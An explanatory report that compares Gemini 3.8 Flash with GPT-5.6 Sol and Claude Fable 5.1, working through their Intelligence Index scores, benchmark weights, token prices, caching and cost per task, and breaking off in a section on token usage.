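# Gemini 3.8 Flash compared with Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol: benchmark scores and cost

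## What is Gemini 3.8 Flash, and which models was it compared with?

Gemini 3.8 Flash is a large language model that takes in text, images, audio and video and replies in text. Google released it on 2 September 2026 as the newest model in Flash, the fast, low-priced line of its Gemini family. Developers call it from their own programs through an API and pay for what they use. Consumers with a Google AI subscription can use it in the Gemini app and Google Search. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, recommends it for software engineering, agent tasks and complex office work in its model card, *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026).

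Two much costlier models came out shortly before Gemini 3.8 Flash: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Each was then the strongest model its maker sold to the general public. On 1 September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, gave Fable 5.1 a score of 66 and Sol a score of 61 on its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several tests on a scale of 0 to 100. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 59 on the same version of the index, at a lower average cost per task than either. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* describes the model as "often approaching the performance of higher-cost frontier models", where "frontier" means the most capable models of the day. Flash Cyber is a separate model with separate results, and Google offers it only to vetted defenders of computer systems.

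### Tokens and list prices

Companies that sell access to language models bill by the token, which is a word or part of one. Buyers pay one rate for input, which is everything they send to the model, and a higher rate for output, which is everything the model generates. These models write out intermediate reasoning before answering, so much of the output may never reach the reader. Google charges for these "thinking tokens" at the output rate.

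At early September 2026 prices, a 1,000-token question that leads to 2,000 tokens of reasoning and answer costs about 0.8 cents on Gemini 3.8 Flash, 4.4 cents on GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 cents on Claude Fable 5.1. These estimates use the same token counts for all three models, but in practice the counts differ.

List prices, in US dollars per million tokens:

| Model | Period | Input | Cached input | Output |
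|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September to 31 December 2026 | 0.75 | 0.075 | 3.75 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | from 1 January 2027 | 1.50 | 0.15 | 7.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | at launch, 9 July 2026 | 5.00 | 0.50 | 30.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | from 21 August 2026 | 4.00 | 0.40 | 20.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | from 1 September 2026 | 10.00 | 0.25 | 50.00 |

In September, Sol's input and output rates were a little over five times Gemini's, and Fable's were a little over thirteen times Gemini's. Those multiples are partly due to a temporary discount. When Google doubles Gemini's price in January, they will fall to about 2.7 and 6.7 if the other two makers keep their September rates.

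The middle price column shows the price of cached input, which matters a great deal for long jobs. When a model is repairing a program, for example, the software around it resends the same code at every step, along with a record of all the steps so far. The provider can store the processed form of this repeated material, called cached input, and charge less for reusing it. Providers call each reuse a cache read.

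Sending 100,000 tokens of code to Fable 5.1 twenty times uses two million input tokens, which cost $20 at the full rate. With caching, the first pass costs $1.25, because Anthropic charges $12.50 per million tokens to store material for five minutes, and the other nineteen cost about 48 cents in total. Those nineteen passes would have cost $1.90 with the previous model, Fable 5. Anthropic cut the cache-read price from $1 to 25 cents per million tokens with this release and left its other prices unchanged. As a result, Fable 5.1 is cheaper than Sol on cached input, although it is by far the most expensive of the three models on fresh input.

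### The two flagships

OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 in three sizes. Its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (26 June 2026), introduced Sol as the flagship, Terra as a balanced model for everyday work and Luna as the fast, affordable one. At first only a small group of partners could use them, because the US government had asked for a limited preview. General access opened on 9 July, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here* (2026).

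On 30 July, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% and Terra's by 20% but left Sol's unchanged, according to its *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). It then cut Sol's price by 20% for input and a third for output on 21 August, the date on AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). Gemini 3.8 Flash appeared less than two weeks later, so any comparison that uses Sol's July price makes Google's model look cheaper relative to Sol than it was. Sol's lower price is promotional, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* guarantees it only "at least through November 21, 2026". The same page says that if a request exceeds 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI doubles the input rate and raises the output rate by half for the whole request.

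Claude Fable 5.1 is the top model in Anthropic's openly available range. Below it are Claude Opus 5, at $5 for input and $25 for output, Claude Sonnet 5, at $2 and $10, and Claude Haiku 4.5, at $1 and $5. In *Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic advises most customers to start with Opus 5 and move up to Fable for demanding reasoning, for long-running agent work, or when Opus 5 falls short in their own tests. Claude Mythos 5.1 has the same capabilities and price as Fable but is available by invitation only.

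When Anthropic's safety filters flag a request to Fable 5.1, for instance one about biology or computer security, the system can pass it to a cheaper Opus model. Artificial Analysis left this fallback on during its tests, as it is by default for customers, and Opus models produced about 4% of the output tokens. Fable 5.1's score of 66 therefore includes a small contribution from Opus models.

### Effort levels

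All three models have a setting for how much they reason before answering. Sol's has six levels: "none", "low", "medium", "high", "xhigh" and "max". A higher setting usually gives better answers on hard problems but uses more tokens, so the cost of using the same model at the same list price can vary widely.

On the day OpenAI launched the three GPT-5.6 models, the programmer Simon Willison asked each one to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, once at each of the six reasoning settings (*GPT-5.6*, 2026). The cheapest of the eighteen drawings, from Luna with no reasoning, cost 0.71 cents. The most expensive, from Sol at max, cost 48.55 cents, or 68 times as much. Part of that difference comes from Luna's lower price per token, so the effect of the reasoning setting alone is smaller.

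Artificial Analysis isolated the effect better by running Fable 5.1 alone through the whole Intelligence Index at five effort settings. From low effort to max, output rose elevenfold, from 13.1 million tokens to 143.7 million, and the score rose from 58 to 66. The step from xhigh to max added only one of those eight points.

Effort labels aren't equivalent across makers. Sol at medium effort used about 12 million tokens on the index, slightly fewer than Fable 5.1 at low. OpenAI sets Sol to medium by default, while Anthropic sets Fable 5.1 to high. The figures of 61 and 66 are both for max effort, so a customer who keeps the default settings will pay less and probably get somewhat weaker performance than in the headline comparison. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* warns that the model's higher settings may use more tokens, and suggests a lower setting or the older 3.7 Flash for customers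 who need to use fewer.

### Benchmarks and agentic evaluations

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models on the same test. The simplest kind works like a written exam. In Humanity's Last Exam, for example, a model answers hard questions from many academic subjects, and its score is the percentage it gets right. Fable 5.1 scored 59.1% in Artificial Analysis's run. Each question takes one request and one reply, however long the model reasons before replying.

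Agentic evaluations are closer to a job, because the model gets a goal and some tools and works through many steps before the result is scored. The coding benchmark DeepSWE, for example, tests whether a model can turn a short request into a working change in an existing body of code (Shao, 2026, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*). To do that, the model might search the files, edit one, run the program, read the error message and try again, dozens of times. Another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, sets tasks that a model must complete by typing commands into a computer.

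The distinction affects cost as well as difficulty. Each step in an agentic evaluation is a new request that includes the earlier steps, so cache reads make up most of the input. A model that takes more steps to reach the same result can cost more, even if its price per token is low.

### The Flash line and the missing Pro

Google uses the name Flash for the smallest and fastest versions of its models. They suit customers who want quick answers at a low price and can accept a little less ability. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, calls Flash the company's "workhorse" series. In the summer of 2026, Google had no new model in its flagship Pro line, where one would expect to find a rival to Sol or Fable.

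Google launched Gemini 3.5 Flash, the first model in its 3.5 generation, on 19 May at its annual developer conference. Android Authority (2026) reported that the model was becoming the default for billions of users in the Gemini app and Google Search, and that it beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding and agentic benchmarks. Google wrote in its launch post, *Gemini 3.5*, that its staff were already using 3.5 Pro and that it expected to release that model the next month.

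Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September, after 3.6 Flash on 21 July and 3.7 Flash on 13 August. It was Google's fourth Flash model in 106 days. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash* reports that the score on DeepSWE rose from 49.0% with 3.6 Flash to 65.3% with 3.7 Flash, and the score on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, rose from 17.0% to 30.4%. Google also set the price of 3.7 Flash at half the launch price of 3.6 Flash. It built 3.8 Flash on 3.7 Flash and kept the discount. The price will double in January 2027, returning to the launch price of 3.6 Flash.

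The explanation for why Flash advanced while Pro stalled is partly second-hand. Shao, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, writes that Google discarded internal candidates for 3.5 Pro because they did not improve enough on Flash. Smaller models also take less computing capacity to modify, so several teams can try different ideas at once, and Google said in its second-quarter earnings call that computing supply was still tight. Growing demand also favored smaller models, as traffic through Google's model APIs had risen from 16 billion to 22 billion tokens a minute in one quarter. Google also credits AI agents that ran in long loops to test and refine the 3.8 models, but gives no figure for how much they contributed. Shao suggests that such methods may work better on small models than on large ones.

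By August, it looked possible that Google would cancel Gemini 3.5 Pro. Axios' *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model* (2026) reports that Google would not discuss the model's fate and pointed to its training of Gemini 4. In early September, Google's website still listed 3.5 Pro as "coming soon". The more capable model that Google later released was numbered Gemini 4 instead, as Google's *What's new in Gemini 4 Argon* shows.

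Google had no new Pro model, so Flash was its best, and comparing Google with OpenAI and Anthropic meant comparing Flash with their flagships. In July, the results table in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* included GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of OpenAI's three sizes. By September, Google itself was comparing 3.8 Flash with "larger frontier models".

On price alone, the July comparison is still the most natural one. After its price cut, Luna costs $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output, well below Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Claude Haiku 4.5 costs only a third more than Google's model. Customers who don't need a flagship can also consider these two, and Gemini 3.8 Flash isn't necessarily the best value among the cheap models just because it costs less than Sol and Fable.

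## What does a score of 59 measure, and how large was the gap?

Gemini 3.8 Flash's score of 59 is a weighted average of its results on the nine evaluations in version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced that version on 6 August and used it for all three models' September scores.

### The nine evaluations

| Evaluation | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|
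| GDPval-AA v2 | Produce reports, spreadsheets and other files for professional tasks | 20% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Complete computing tasks by typing commands | 16% |
| τ³-Banking | Handle banking tasks with software tools | 14% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer hard academic questions | 12% |
| AA-Omniscience | Answer factual questions, or decline to answer | 8% for accuracy, 4% for not hallucinating |
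| SciCode | Write Python code for scientific problems | 8% |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer multiple-choice science questions | 6% |
| AA-LCR | Reason about long documents | 6% |
| CritPt | Solve physics problems | 6% |

The top three rows are agentic evaluations, which together carry half the weight. GDPval-AA v2 uses 220 work tasks that OpenAI collected from 44 occupations. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the model has up to 250 turns to finish each task, where a turn is one message from the model and the tool calls that go with it. The model can search the web, run code and look at images, and it submits finished files. Another language model then compares two models' files for the same task, without seeing the models' names, and picks the better set.

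Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks in areas such as software engineering, data processing and computer security. The model tries each task three times. An attempt counts only if the result passes all of the task's automatic checks.

τ³-Banking comes from the company Sierra and tests how well a model uses tools in a banking setting. It replaced a telecoms test from the same series. In that older test, the model played a customer-service agent and a second model played the customer. The score depended on the state of things at the end, for example whether the customer's mobile data worked.

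The other six evaluations are closer to written exams. Artificial Analysis uses the 2,158 text-only questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which the model answers without tools. GPQA Diamond has four options per question, so random guessing would score about 25%. In SciCode, the model gets the earlier steps of a scientific problem, with background notes, and writes the Python function for the next step.

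AA-Omniscience gives two results. Accuracy is the share of its 6,000 questions that the model answers correctly. The second result covers only the questions the model did not get right, and it is higher when the model more often declined to answer instead of guessing. A confident wrong answer counts as a hallucination.

Each agentic test runs in a harness, the software that gives a model its prompts, tools and limits. Artificial Analysis uses the same harness for every model in a given test. This makes the comparison fair, but a model may do better or worse in its maker's own products, which use different software. The index also consists mainly of English text, so Gemini 3.8 Flash's score hardly reflects its ability to take in audio and video.

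Artificial Analysis (2026) published the weights for version 4.1 on 16 June, and they still applied on 2 September. The methodology's version history lists two changes for 4.1.1: a newer edition of τ³-Banking, and a new grading model for Humanity's Last Exam, AA-LCR and AA-Omniscience. The weights next changed in version 4.2.

A calculation supports this for the two coding tests. *Gemini 3.8 Flash (high) vs. Claude Fable 5.1*, on the comparison site LLMBase, gives Fable 5.1 a combined coding score of 81.6. That matches the average of its scores on Terminal-Bench (91.4%) and SciCode (62.0%) if Terminal-Bench counts double, as it does with weights of 16% and 8%. Equal weights would give 76.7.

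### From test results to one number

To get the index, Artificial Analysis puts each result on a scale of 0 to 100, multiplies it by its weight and adds up the products:

Index = 0.20 × GDPval-AA + 0.16 × Terminal-Bench + 0.14 × τ³-Banking + 0.12 × Humanity's Last Exam + 0.08 × Omniscience accuracy + 0.04 × Omniscience non-hallucination + 0.08 × SciCode + 0.06 × GPQA + 0.06 × AA-LCR + 0.06 × CritPt

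Most of the results are already percentages. The exception is GDPval-AA, whose judges only pick the better of two submissions. Artificial Analysis turns those choices into Elo ratings. A model's expected win rate against another depends only on the difference between their ratings. On the standard Elo scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons, and a model rated 200 points above should win about 76%. Artificial Analysis anchored the scale by setting the performance of human experts at 1,000.

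The company's front page in August gave the formula for converting a rating into an index component. In percentage terms, Artificial Analysis used:

Component = 100 × (Elo − 500) / 2,000

An Elo rating of 500 becomes 0 on the component's scale, and 2,500 becomes 100. The human baseline of 1,000 becomes 25. Each 100 Elo points add 5 points to the component, which has a weight of 20%, so they add 1 point to the index.

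Fable 5.1 is the best model for trying the whole calculation because Artificial Analysis gave the most component scores for it. Its GDPval-AA rating of 1,853 converts to 67.7, which adds 13.5 points to the index. Terminal-Bench adds 14.6 points, Humanity's Last Exam 7.1, and SciCode 5.0. Omniscience adds 5.4 for accuracy and 1.1 for not hallucinating. Together, these tests account for 46.7 points and 68% of the index's weight. LLMBase lists Fable's unrounded index score as 65.7, so the other four tests must have added about 19 points, which requires an average score of about 59 on them.

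The same arithmetic helps explain Google's progress. Artificial Analysis' *Google has released Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reports that the new model scores 3 points higher than Gemini 3.7 Flash, with the largest single gain on τ³-Banking, from 33% to 45%. That test has a weight of 14%, so the 12-point gain added 1.7 points to the index, more than half of the total improvement.

τ³-Banking's share of the gain is slightly larger when calculated from LLMBase's decimal scores. LLMBase lists Gemini 3.8 Flash at 58.7 and, in *Gemini 3.7 Flash (high) vs. GPT-5.6 Sol (max)*, Gemini 3.7 Flash at 56.0, a difference of 2.7 points. Without τ³-Banking, the gain would have been about one point.

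Artificial Analysis also credits Terminal-Bench and GDPval-AA with part of the improvement. Coding as a whole can't have contributed much, because Gemini's combined coding score rose only from 76.1 to 76.3, which adds about 0.05 points to the index. If Terminal-Bench rose by one point, SciCode must have fallen by about 1.4. Most of the remaining gain probably came from GDPval-AA, where a rise of about 100 Elo points would be enough to explain it.

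### Why 59 does not mean 59% of tasks solved

The score is not a success rate, as the GDPval-AA component shows. A model that performed exactly as well as the human experts would get 25 on that component because the ends of the scale were set at 500 and 2,500, not because the experts failed three quarters of the tasks. Different end points would change every model's index score.

The index also weights individual tasks and questions unequally. One Terminal-Bench task, solved on all three attempts, is worth 0.18 index points, as much as 32 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, which are worth less than 0.006 points each.

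A model can earn some index points without solving anything. If it declined every question in AA-Omniscience, it would get zero for accuracy but full marks for not hallucinating, which would be worth 4 index points. Random guessing on GPQA Diamond would add another 1.5.

For the same reason, ratios between scores have little meaning. Gemini's 59 is 89% of Fable's 66, but that doesn't mean Gemini has 89% of Fable's ability. Differences in points are easier to interpret, because the weights can be used to convert them back into test results.

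The score also depends on how hard the chosen tests are. The same Gemini model at the same setting scores 41 in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.8 Flash vs GPT-5.6 Sol*, which uses the later version 4.3.2.

### The gap at each effort level

The table gives each model's score at each setting. Sol's scores come from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol vs Grok 4.3*. For Fable's medium and high settings, the table shows only the range covering all five of its settings.

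| Effort level | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | not tested | 42 | not tested |
| Low | 52 | 51 | 58 |
| Medium | 57 | 56 | 58 to 66 |
| High | 59 | 57 | 58 to 66 |
| Xhigh | no such setting | 59 | 65 |
| Max | no such setting | 61 | 66 |

Gemini at its highest setting scores the same as Sol at one step below maximum. At settings with the same name, Gemini is ahead by one or two points. Sol leads only at max, a setting Gemini lacks. Effort labels aren't equivalent across makers, so this doesn't prove that Gemini is stronger at equal effort. But customers who leave Sol at its default setting, medium, get a model that scores 56, three points below Gemini at high.

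Fable's lowest setting scores 58, one point below Gemini's best. Both scores are rounded, so the true difference could be anywhere from near zero to near two points. A customer can therefore get roughly Gemini's best score from Fable with very little reasoning, and up to eight more points at higher settings.

The choice of setting affects the score more than the choice between Gemini and Sol does. Sol gains ten points from low to max. Gemini gains seven from low to high, five of them between low and medium.

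LLMBase gives the scores to one decimal place, with Gemini at 58.7, Sol at 60.9 and Fable at 65.7. Gemini therefore trails Sol by 2.2 points and Fable by 7.0. To gain 2.2 points on Terminal-Bench alone, a model would have to solve about twelve more of the 89 tasks. On GDPval-AA alone, it would need 220 more Elo points, enough to win nearly four out of five comparisons with its earlier version. Gaining seven points on Terminal-Bench alone would take 39 more tasks, so Fable's lead almost certainly comes from several tests.

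Gemini 3.6 Flash scores 52 at high effort, so the Flash line gained seven points between 21 July and 2 September. Gemini 3.8 Flash trailed Fable 5.1 by about as much as the Flash line gained in those six weeks. It trailed Sol by two points, less than the gain from 3.7 to 3.8 Flash. Four other models in Artificial Analysis' September ranking scored between Gemini and Fable 5.1: Claude Opus 5 (63), Claude Fable 5 (62), and Sol and Grok 4.6 (both 61).

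### Which tests produced the gap

Artificial Analysis' release articles and LLMBase's comparisons give only some of the component scores. The table also includes Gemini 3.7 Flash because it has some of the scores that are missing for its successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash. A dash marks a score that neither source gives.

| Component and weight | Gemini 3.7 Flash (high) | Gemini 3.8 Flash (high) | GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) |
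|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole index, unrounded | 56.0 | 58.7 | 60.9 | 65.7 |
| Both coding tests, 24% | 76.1 | 76.3 | 77.4 | 81.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, 16% | about 86 | – | about 88 | 91.4 |
| SciCode, 8% | 56.8 | – | 56.1 | 62.0 |
| GDPval-AA v2, converted, 20% | – | – | – | 67.7 |
| τ³-Banking, 14% | 33 | 45 | – | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 12% | 47.9 | – | 49.5 | 59.1 |
| Omniscience accuracy, 8% | – | – | – | 67.2 |
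| Omniscience non-hallucination, 4% | – | – | – | 27.4 |
| GPQA Diamond, 6% | 94.5 | – | 94.1 | – |
| AA-LCR, 6% | 80.0 | – | 77.7 | – |

The two approximate Terminal-Bench figures are calculated from the combined coding score and the SciCode score. Sol's results on Humanity's Last Exam and AA-LCR may predate the August change of graders. If so, its current scores are probably slightly higher.

Coding accounts for little of the gap between Gemini and Sol. The two coding tests together make up 24% of the index. Sol leads Gemini by 1.1 points on them combined, which contributes 0.3 points to its 2.2-point lead on the index. Fable leads Gemini by 5.3 points on coding, which contributes 1.3 points to its 7.0-point lead.

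The older Gemini model's results suggest where the remaining 1.9 points of Sol's lead come from. Gemini 3.7 Flash already beat Sol narrowly on GPQA Diamond, SciCode and AA-LCR, and trailed it narrowly on Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench. These five tests carry 48% of the weight, but Sol's net advantage across them was only 0.3 index points. Sol led Gemini 3.7 Flash by 4.9 points overall, so about 4.6 points must have come from GDPval-AA, τ³-Banking, AA-Omniscience and CritPt.

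Google then closed part of that gap with its large gain on τ³-Banking. Sol's remaining lead was probably mostly in professional tasks, factual knowledge and physics, and perhaps still in banking. If so, buyers would notice a smaller difference than they would expect from the index when they want answers to science questions or help with long documents, and a larger one when they want finished office work.

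Fable's lead is broader, covering Humanity's Last Exam as well as coding. Fable scored 59.1% on the exam, 11 percentage points above Gemini 3.7 Flash. If Gemini 3.8 Flash did about as well as its predecessor, the exam accounts for another 1.3 index points of the gap. The other tests would then account for the remaining 4.4 points or so. They include GDPval-AA, on which Fable has the highest rating that Artificial Analysis had measured.

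GPQA Diamond, by contrast, hardly separated the top models any more. Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash both scored about 94%, which added between 5.6 and 5.7 points to each model's index score. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the test from the index on 4 September because it was saturated, meaning the best models scored too close to the maximum. A saturated test raises every model's index score and makes the gaps between models look smaller than they would on harder questions.

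### How certain is the gap?

Every component has some statistical error because each test contains a limited number of tasks. Terminal-Bench, for example, has only 89. For a model that passes about 88% of its attempts, that produces an error of roughly two to three and a half percentage points, or 0.3 to 0.6 points on the index. The error in comparing two models is smaller when both attempt the same tasks, as they do here, because an unusually hard task lowers both scores. Humanity's Last Exam has far more questions, so it contributes only about 0.1 points of error to the index.

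GDPval-AA scores also depend on the judges and on the other models in the comparison. Fable 5.1 leads Claude Opus 5 by 1,853 to 1,824, but their confidence intervals overlap, so their order is uncertain. That 29-point Elo lead adds 0.3 points to Fable 5.1's index score. Ratings can also shift over time. Claude Fable 5's rating fell from 1,818 in June to about 1,723 by September. A drop of that size would lower a model's index score by nearly one point if Artificial Analysis carried it over, but it currently freezes the rating used in the index. This keeps old scores stable, but two models may have earned their ratings against different opponents.

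The update of 6 August shows how much grading can affect scores. For Humanity's Last Exam, AA-LCR and AA-Omniscience, a language model decides whether an answer agrees with the reference answer. Artificial Analysis replaced three older graders with GPT-5.6 Luna, which had agreed well with human judgment in the company's checks, and moved τ³-Banking to an edition that fixed grading errors. Most models' index scores changed by less than a point. The largest change was for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 at its xhigh setting, which gained 2.7 points without any change to the model. That gain is larger than the gap between Gemini and Sol.

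The index still had at least one known flaw on release day. SciCode stopped each program after 60 seconds, so it marked some slow but correct code as wrong. Artificial Analysis raised the limit to 300 seconds in version 4.2. The flaw may have lowered one of the three models' scores more than the others. But SciCode makes up only 8% of the index, so a model's SciCode score would have to be off by more than 12 points to change its index score by one point.

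With errors of this size, Sol's lead of 2.2 points is fairly thin. Sol at max was probably the stronger model on this mix of tests, but the index is a poor guide to which of the two would do better on a given job. Fable's lead of 7.0 points is much more reliable, because errors could produce it only if they favored Fable by a wide margin on several tests.

Fable's score is also uncertain because roughly 4% of its output tokens came from Opus models through the safety fallback. If, without the fallback, Fable had answered the flagged requests about as well as it answered the rest, its score would probably have been much the same. Opus 5 scores only three points lower on the whole index, and 4% of three points is about 0.1. If the filters had instead blocked those requests and each had scored zero, Fable could have lost about 4% of its score, or 2.6 points. It would then have had about 63,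 still four points more than Gemini.

Both estimates assume that 4% of the tokens correspond to 4% of the score. The true share could be higher, for example if the flagged requests came mainly from heavily weighted tests or led to short answers. Still, the fallback would have to account for more than a tenth of Fable's score to eliminate its lead over Gemini. For a customer who works in biology or computer security, where the filters are most likely to flag requests, the Opus models may do much more than 4% of the work, which makes Fable's score of 66 a less reliable guide.

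## Why did it cost less per task?

The average Intelligence Index task cost $0.58 on Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort, $0.95 on GPT-5.6 Sol at max and $3.69 on Claude Fable 5.1 at max. Gemini cost the least because of its low token prices. Sol's token prices were 5.3 times Gemini's, but a task on Sol cost only 1.6 times as much because Gemini used far more tokens.

### How the calculation works

For each of the nine evaluations, Artificial Analysis counts five kinds of tokens: fresh input, cache writes, cache reads, reasoning and answers. It multiplies each count by the provider's price for that kind of token and adds up the results. Dividing by the number of tasks gives the average bill for one task in that evaluation. The company then weights the nine averages as it does in the index itself:

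Cost per task = sum over all evaluations of [weight × (token bill for the evaluation ÷ number of tasks)]

Suppose a Terminal-Bench task on Gemini uses 100,000 tokens of fresh input, a million tokens read from cache and 50,000 tokens of output, which costs about 34 cents. Terminal-Bench has a weight of 16%, so it adds 5.4 cents to the cost per task. Now suppose an AA-Omniscience question uses 200 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, which costs about 0.8 cents. That test has a weight of 12%, so it adds less than a tenth of a cent, even though running all 6,000 of its questions would cost $46, more than the $30 for the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks.

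The cost per task therefore depends mostly on the long agentic evaluations, while the total cost also depends heavily on thousands of short questions. When Artificial Analysis introduced the measure in June, it described a simpler calculation, the total cost divided by the number of tasks. That can't be how it arrived at $0.58, because Gemini's whole run cost $826 and covered roughly 9,000 tasks and questions, or about $0.09 each.

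### The full-run bills

The whole-run figures count each task once, even where Artificial Analysis repeated it to get a more reliable score.

| Model and effort | Cost per task | Output tokens, whole run | Cost of output | Cost of input and caching | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | $0.58 | 120 million | $450 | $376 | $826 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | $0.95 | 70 million | $1,400 | $617 | $2,017 |
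| Claude Fable 5.1, max | $3.69 | 144 million | $7,185 | $1,338 | $8,523 |

The cost of output is the number of output tokens times the list price, and the next column is the rest of the bill. Gemini produced 1.7 times as many output tokens as Sol, but its output cost less than a third as much because its price was $3.75 per million tokens instead of $20. Fable produced only a fifth more tokens than Gemini, and at Gemini's price its output would have cost about $540.

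Fable's output cost in this table may be slightly too high, because Opus models wrote about 4% of the output through the safety fallback. If Anthropic bills those tokens at the Opus rate of $25, the output cost falls by about $140 and the remainder rises by the same amount.

Artificial Analysis gave Fable's cost per task as $3.76 in its release article, seven cents more than the figure in the table. Caching is the most likely reason for the difference. Artificial Analysis estimates cost by combining the token counts from the test with live measurements of how often a model's input comes from the cache, so a published cost can change without a new test. In an average task, Fable reads nearly two million tokens from the cache at 25 cents per million, while tokens that miss the cache cost $10 per million. If four in every thousand of those cached tokens missed the cache instead, the cost per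 task would rise by about seven cents.

### What the rest of the bill pays for

Long documents account for little of the input. AA-LCR, the long-document test, has 100 questions with about 100,000 tokens of text each. At the full input price, those ten million tokens cost $7.50 on Gemini, $40 on Sol and $100 on Fable. The 8,158 questions in AA-Omniscience and Humanity's Last Exam are short, and if they average 300 tokens, their input costs less than $2 in total on Gemini.

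Nearly all of Gemini's $376 must therefore come from the three agentic evaluations. They have 406 tasks in total, so input and caching cost roughly 90 cents per task.

A separate calculation gives a similar result. Artificial Analysis reports that Gemini used an average of 48,000 output tokens per task, weighted the same way as the cost. At $3.75 per million, that is 18 cents, which leaves 40 cents of the $0.58 for input and caching. The agentic tests have half the weight in the index, so 90 cents for each of their tasks would add about 45 cents. The two estimates differ slightly, but input is the larger part of Gemini's cost per task in both. Output is the larger part of the whole-run bill, at 54%, because the short questions need a lot of reasoning and very little input.

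Artificial Analysis estimates that the cut in the price of cache reads lowered Fable's cost by about $1.40 per task. The cut was 75 cents per million tokens, so the average task read about 1.9 million tokens from the cache. Those reads now cost about 47 cents, or an eighth of Fable's cost per task. Without the cut, they would have cost about $1.87, and the average task would have cost $5.16.

The same 1.9 million cache reads would cost 14 cents at Gemini's price and 75 cents at Sol's. Fable's low price for cache reads is one reason its input and caching cost only 3.6 times as much as Gemini's over the whole run, while its output cost 16 times as much.

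OpenAI and Anthropic both charge 1.25 times the fresh-input rate to store tokens in the cache on their flagships, which comes to $5 per million tokens on Sol. OpenAI had no such charge before GPT-5.6. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) defends the charge on the grounds that cached tokens take up memory whether or not anyone reuses them.

### Price against usage

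Sol's September prices for fresh input, cached input and output were all exactly 5⅓ times Gemini's, which makes it easy to separate the effect of price from the effect of usage. The tokens Gemini used for an average task would have cost $3.09 at Sol's prices, or slightly more with OpenAI's markup for cache writes. The tokens Sol used cost $0.95, so Gemini's usage, weighted by price, was about 3.3 times Sol's.

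Gemini also used 3.2 times as many output tokens per task as Sol at max: 48,000, compared with the 15,000 that Artificial Analysis reported for Sol when GPT-5.6 came out in July.

Over the whole run, Gemini's usage was only 2.2 times Sol's. The difference between the two ratios suggests that Gemini is especially wordy on agentic tasks, which count for more in the cost per task. A customer who mostly asks single questions could therefore save more with Gemini than the ratio of $0.95 to $0.58 implies, and one who runs long agents could save less.

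Sol's price cut in August had already narrowed the cost gap with Gemini. If Sol still used about 15,000 output tokens per task in September, output accounted for $0.30 of its $0.95 cost per task. At the July prices, the same usage would have cost about $1.26, more than twice Gemini's cost.

Artificial Analysis' own figure for July was lower, at $1.04. The price cuts should have reduced that to about $0.77, so something else must have raised the estimate to $0.95. Artificial Analysis changed its cost method on 30 July and said that the change slightly raised its estimates. It also moved to a newer edition of τ³-Banking a week later. Similarly, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%, but the model's cost per task fell only from $0.55 to $0.53. The difference between the July and September figures is therefore not a reliable measure of how much the price cut saved.

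Google's discount affected the ranking even more, because the same Gemini usage would have cost $1.16 at the standard price due in January.

### Why the cost rose from 3.7 to 3.8 Flash

Gemini 3.7 Flash cost $0.40 per task at high effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026). Google kept the same list prices for 3.8 Flash, but the cost per task rose by about 40%. Google says in its announcement that the new model "works harder" on complex tasks by taking extra reasoning steps and calling tools repeatedly. Artificial Analysis also found that it used 30% more output tokens per task and took more turns in the agentic evaluations.

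The extra output accounts for only 4 cents of the 18-cent increase per task. Output rose 30% to 48,000 tokens per task, an increase of about 11,000. The other 14 cents must come from input and caching, whose cost rose by about half, from roughly 26 to 40 cents.

More turns can have this effect because each new request includes the earlier turns. For example, an agent that takes 20 turns and adds 5,000 tokens to the record at each one would send 1.05 million tokens of input over the whole task, of which 100,000 are new and the rest come from the cache. On Gemini, that input would cost 14.6 cents. With 26 turns, the input would grow to 1.76 million tokens and cost 21.9 cents, so 30% more turns would raise the input cost by 50%. If the output per turn stayed the same, total output would rise by 30%. 3.8 Flash showed about the same increases in input cost and output, so more turns alone could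 account for most of its extra cost.

Fable 5.1 also cost more per task than Fable 5, although its list prices were no higher. The cost rose 20%, from $3.14 to $3.76, even though Anthropic had cut the price of cache reads by three quarters. Artificial Analysis attributes the increase to Fable 5.1 producing about 1.7 times as much output.

### Thirty percent more tokens, or nearly twice as many?

Gemini 3.8 Flash generated 120 million tokens over the whole index, 88% more than the 64 million generated by 3.7 Flash, but its tokens per task rose by only 30%. The increases can differ this much because the two measures weight the evaluations very differently.

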